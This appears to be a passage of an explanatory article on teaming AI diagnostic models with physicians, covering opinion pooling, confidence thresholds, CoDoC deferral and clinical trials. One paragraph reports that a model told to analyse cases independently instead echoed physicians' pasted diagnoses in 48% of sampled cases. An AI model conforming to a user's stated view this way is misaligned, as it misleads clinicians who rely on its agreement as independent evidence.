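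Adding one physician to any of the models improved the results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases and usually ranked it first. Physicians listed it in 51% of all cases, so the cases the models missed were also harder for physicians. The models' errors were more like each other's than like the physicians', so a second model is a worse check on the first than a physician of similar accuracy would be.

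The rule did not use stated confidence, so miscalibrated figures could not affect it, but a physician who was nearly certain also counted for no more than one who was guessing. Zöller and colleagues think the gains may be smaller in practice, because editors had chosen the cases partly for their educational value. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and adding physicians helped the best of them least, so newer models may benefit even less.

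Pooling several opinions on every patient would be expensive. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking for another physician's opinion only when the first physician disagrees with the models or is unsure. In the table of 100 cases, this would mean 34 extra opinions if errors were independent and 26 if they were shared. But no one would recheck the cases in which the physician and the models made the same mistake, unless the physician was unsure.

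### Dividing cases by confidence

Suppose a hospital uses the model and the doctor from the pooling example, accepts any diagnosis given with at least 80% confidence, and passes other cases on. In 100 cases, the model gives a diagnosis with 75% confidence, and 90 of those diagnoses are correct. All 100 cases therefore go to the doctor, who doesn't see the model's answers. She reports 90% confidence each time and never asks for help, but she is right in only 70 cases. The rule has taken up her time and reduced the number of correct diagnoses from 90 to 70. If both sets of confidence figures had been recalibrated, the hospital would have accepted the model's diagnosis in all 100 cases, and the doctor would have asked for help with any that reached her.

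If a model passes a case to a doctor whenever it is less than 80% sure, some cases can go to the less accurate judge even when everyone is well calibrated. A model that is 75% sure should keep a case if the available doctor would be right only 60% of the time. A model that is 85% sure should pass the case to a specialist who would be right 95% of the time. The rule should depend on how accurate the next judge is on the cases passed on, which are likely to be harder than average.

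Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a fixed confidence threshold of 80% without any local checking. At least one answer passed the threshold in 28 combinations of model, question set and confidence method. In 12 of those combinations, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong.

Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed dividing cases between AI and clinicians according to how confident each is. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes his study of 227 radiologists, in which an AI program was more accurate than most of them but its advice didn't improve their average accuracy. The advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar therefore suggests that AI read the cases where it is confident and that clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. An overconfident clinician would rarely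 see that advice, even when she needed it.

### Missed diseases and needless tests

A confidence threshold should depend on what each kind of error costs. Let M be the harm from missing a disease and T the harm from a needless test, and suppose the test always gives the right answer. If a patient's probability of disease is p, skipping the test causes an average harm of p × M, and doing it causes (1 − p) × T. Testing is better when

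p > T ÷ (T + M)

| A missed disease is worse than a needless test by a factor of | Test if the probability of disease is above | Confidence needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 19 | 5% | 95% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% |

Ruling out a disease at 80% confidence makes sense only if missing it is at most four times as bad as a needless test. That might be true of a mild infection, but hardly of a pulmonary embolism. If missing an embolism is 19 times as bad as a needless test, a doctor should still order the test when a model puts the probability of no embolism at 90%.

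Miscalibration can put patients on the wrong side of the testing threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and a model gives 1,000 patients a 4% chance of embolism when 8% of them have one. Nobody gets tested, and 80 embolisms go undetected. If a doctor instead gives 1,000 patients a 10% chance when only 2% have an embolism, she tests them all, and 980 of the tests are needless. If a missed embolism does as much harm as 19 needless tests, testing nobody would have done less harm, equivalent to 380 needless tests rather than 980.

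Asking for a doctor's opinion differs from ordering a test because doctors' time is scarce and they can overrule a correct answer as well as a wrong one. Referring a case to a doctor is worthwhile only if the harm she is likely to prevent outweighs the harm she is likely to cause and the time she would spend on it.

### Learning when to pass on a case

Researchers at Google and elsewhere built CoDoC, a system described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). It works with image programs that give each scan a score, not with language models. CoDoC learns from past scans at which scores the clinician did better than the program. For each scan, it needs only the program's score, the clinician's decision and the true result.

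For example, suppose the program classified every mammogram in a certain range of scores as clear, while radiologists recalled 30 of the women for more tests, two of whom had cancer. Sending the mammograms in this range to radiologists would find two more cancers but also cause 28 false alarms. This would be worthwhile if missing a cancer were more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

A setting called λ determines this trade-off. CoDoC maximises

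λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

The formula weighs the share of cancers found against the share of healthy women cleared. Because far more women are healthy than have cancer, weighting the two shares equally (λ = 0.5) makes each missed cancer count for more than each false alarm. In the main British test, 1.6% of the women had cancer, so a missed cancer would count about 61 times as much.

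The program's score doesn't have to be calibrated, since CoDoC learns what each score has meant in practice. This is difficult because cancers are rare. The 12,169 cases used to fit the British version included only 243. With so few, many pairs of thresholds perform equally well on past cases but differently on new ones. Dvijotham and colleagues reduced this problem by smoothing the results across neighbouring scores.

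In the British test of 25,856 women, CoDoC passed uncertain cases to the usual system, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Usual double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Dvijotham and colleagues calculated from old records that CoDoC would have reduced false alarms from about 39 to 31 per 1,000 healthy women. That is a fall of about a fifth, though the preprint's summary gives 25%. CoDoC would also have cut the radiologists' workload by 66%. But radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they were seeing only those a program had passed on.

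For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms with three of five commercial programs. With the other two, no rule based on the program's score could have made a significant improvement. A deferral rule can't help unless the score shows where the clinician is likely to do better.

### Trials in which the doctor decides

Most trials have left the decision to the doctor. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half only the usual sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

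Graders gave points not only for correct diagnoses but also for plausible alternatives, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps, so these scores aren't the share of correct diagnoses. This scoring may favour a model, which can write out complete lists more easily than a physician with an hour for six cases. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompts might have helped the physicians, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that the trial didn't test any explanation for the result.

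In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases and scoring to test 70 physicians working with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its opinion with theirs. This time the physicians' scores improved, from 75% to between 82% and 85%. The new design may have helped, but these physicians also had more experience with chatbots than the earlier group.

The benefit was larger in a trial of difficult kidney cases. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, suggested up to three diagnoses per case. Their lists contained the right diagnosis 57.5% of the time with suggestions from GPT-5 and 37.2% without.

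| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (reasoning score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (reasoning score) | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (right diagnosis listed) | 37% | 57.5% | 77% |

In the kidney trial, the doctors' median confidence was 6 without GPT-5 and 7 with it. If these ratings mean roughly 60% and 70%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about 23 points to about 12, because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

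Other trials also found benefits. In the Spanish simulation, doctors' first three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Cusacovich and colleagues couldn't rule out that this difference was due to chance.

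*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on treatment decisions instead of diagnoses. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental Google model, and one without. Specialists who didn't know which assessments had been made with AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those and 24.3% of the others.

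Better written answers may not lead to healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a model's help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the true effect could range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a small benefit.

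An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings to the Kenyan clinicians and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases, although the clinicians had met the patients and may have known things that weren't in the notes.

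### Should the doctor give her opinion first?

Everett and colleagues compared physicians who saw the model's opinion first with physicians who recorded their own first. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% overall and the others scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, with a margin of error of about eight points. The model was better than the physicians on these cases, so anything that gave it more influence would tend to help, but the same influence could do harm if the model were less accurate.

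The order also affected the model's answers. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. Although Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases. When it hadn't seen any answers, its list included all three of another physician's diagnoses in only 3% of cases. A model's agreement with a doctor is much weaker evidence for the diagnosis if the model has already seen the doctor's opinion. A hospital can avoid this by having the model answer before it receives the doctor's diagnosis, even if the doctor doesn't see the model's answer until later.

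In Bentegeac and colleagues' kidney trial, doctors recorded their own diagnoses before seeing GPT-5's. They corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5's answer was right. Of their 69 right answers, they changed only one to a wrong answer after wrong advice. That suggests very little over-reliance, but the 69 appear to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so the risk when it was wrong is probably higher than one in 69. The trial also had no group that saw GPT-5's answer first, so it can't show whether recording a diagnosis first protected the doctors from over-reliance.

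Knowing that advice is coming may make doctors less careful. In the kidney trial, doctors who were about to see GPT-5's suggestions got 25.4% of their first answers right, compared with 37.2% for doctors who got no suggestions. Chance or differences between the groups could also explain the gap.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a review of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, who found that clinicians did better when they considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case on to the other. Having doctors record their opinion before they see the AI's advice fits this approach. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiments, it reduced the harm from wrong advice, though it probably also makes doctors slower to accept correct advice. A hospital that wants to pool opinions or measure its doctors' calibration has to record the doctors' opinions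 first, because an opinion given after seeing the advice is no longer independent.

### Could the model decide alone?

If a model is much more accurate than the doctor, letting her overrule it can make the results worse. In the table of 100 cases with independent errors, always following the model gives 90 correct diagnoses. If the doctor insists on her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, only 80 are correct. Overruling the model only when she was right would give 97, but that would take excellent discrimination. In the kidney trial, doctors using GPT-5 had the right diagnosis on their list about 20 percentage points less often than if they had accepted its suggestions every time.

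The gap may be even larger for treatment decisions. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five written cases about how to manage a patient, and its median score was 86%. In an earlier study of the same cases, physicians scored 34% with their usual sources and 41% with GPT-4.

These results come from cases that people had already summarised. Goh and colleagues warn against using their trial to justify diagnosis without a physician, because it didn't test whether a model could interview a patient or decide which facts mattered. In Chiu and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by half when it had to gather the information itself. Models' confidence has also been least reliable in ambiguous and incomplete cases.

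A doctor may also have information that the model doesn't. In one of O'Sullivan and colleagues' cases, AMIE judged that one of two measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping must be wrong, because they disagreed. The cardiologist checked the records and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests.

A doctor can't correct a model's mistake if she would make it too, so shared errors weaken the case for keeping her as a check. But the physicians in Zöller and colleagues' study often found diagnoses that the models had missed, and those corrections would be lost without them. If thousands of hospitals rely on one model, they may also all misdiagnose the same kind of patient, a risk that individual doctors don't carry.

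Responsibility is a separate objection. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that researchers should test physicians working with AI because regulations require human oversight. That is a good reason to study teams, but it doesn't show that oversight prevents errors. A doctor who approves hundreds of answers a day is formally responsible for them, but she can't prevent errors if she has no way to tell which answers are wrong. To oversee the model properly, she needs a confidence figure that helps her find the uncertain cases and enough time to examine them.

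Doctors who rarely diagnose patients themselves may also lose the skill. The review *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who rely on a model for answers may stop thinking of possible diagnoses themselves, though much of its evidence comes from opinion papers and surveys. Dividing cases by confidence could make this worse by leaving trainees only the hardest patients. A hospital could have doctors diagnose a random sample of all patients without the model's help, which would give them practice and show whether the model was still more accurate.
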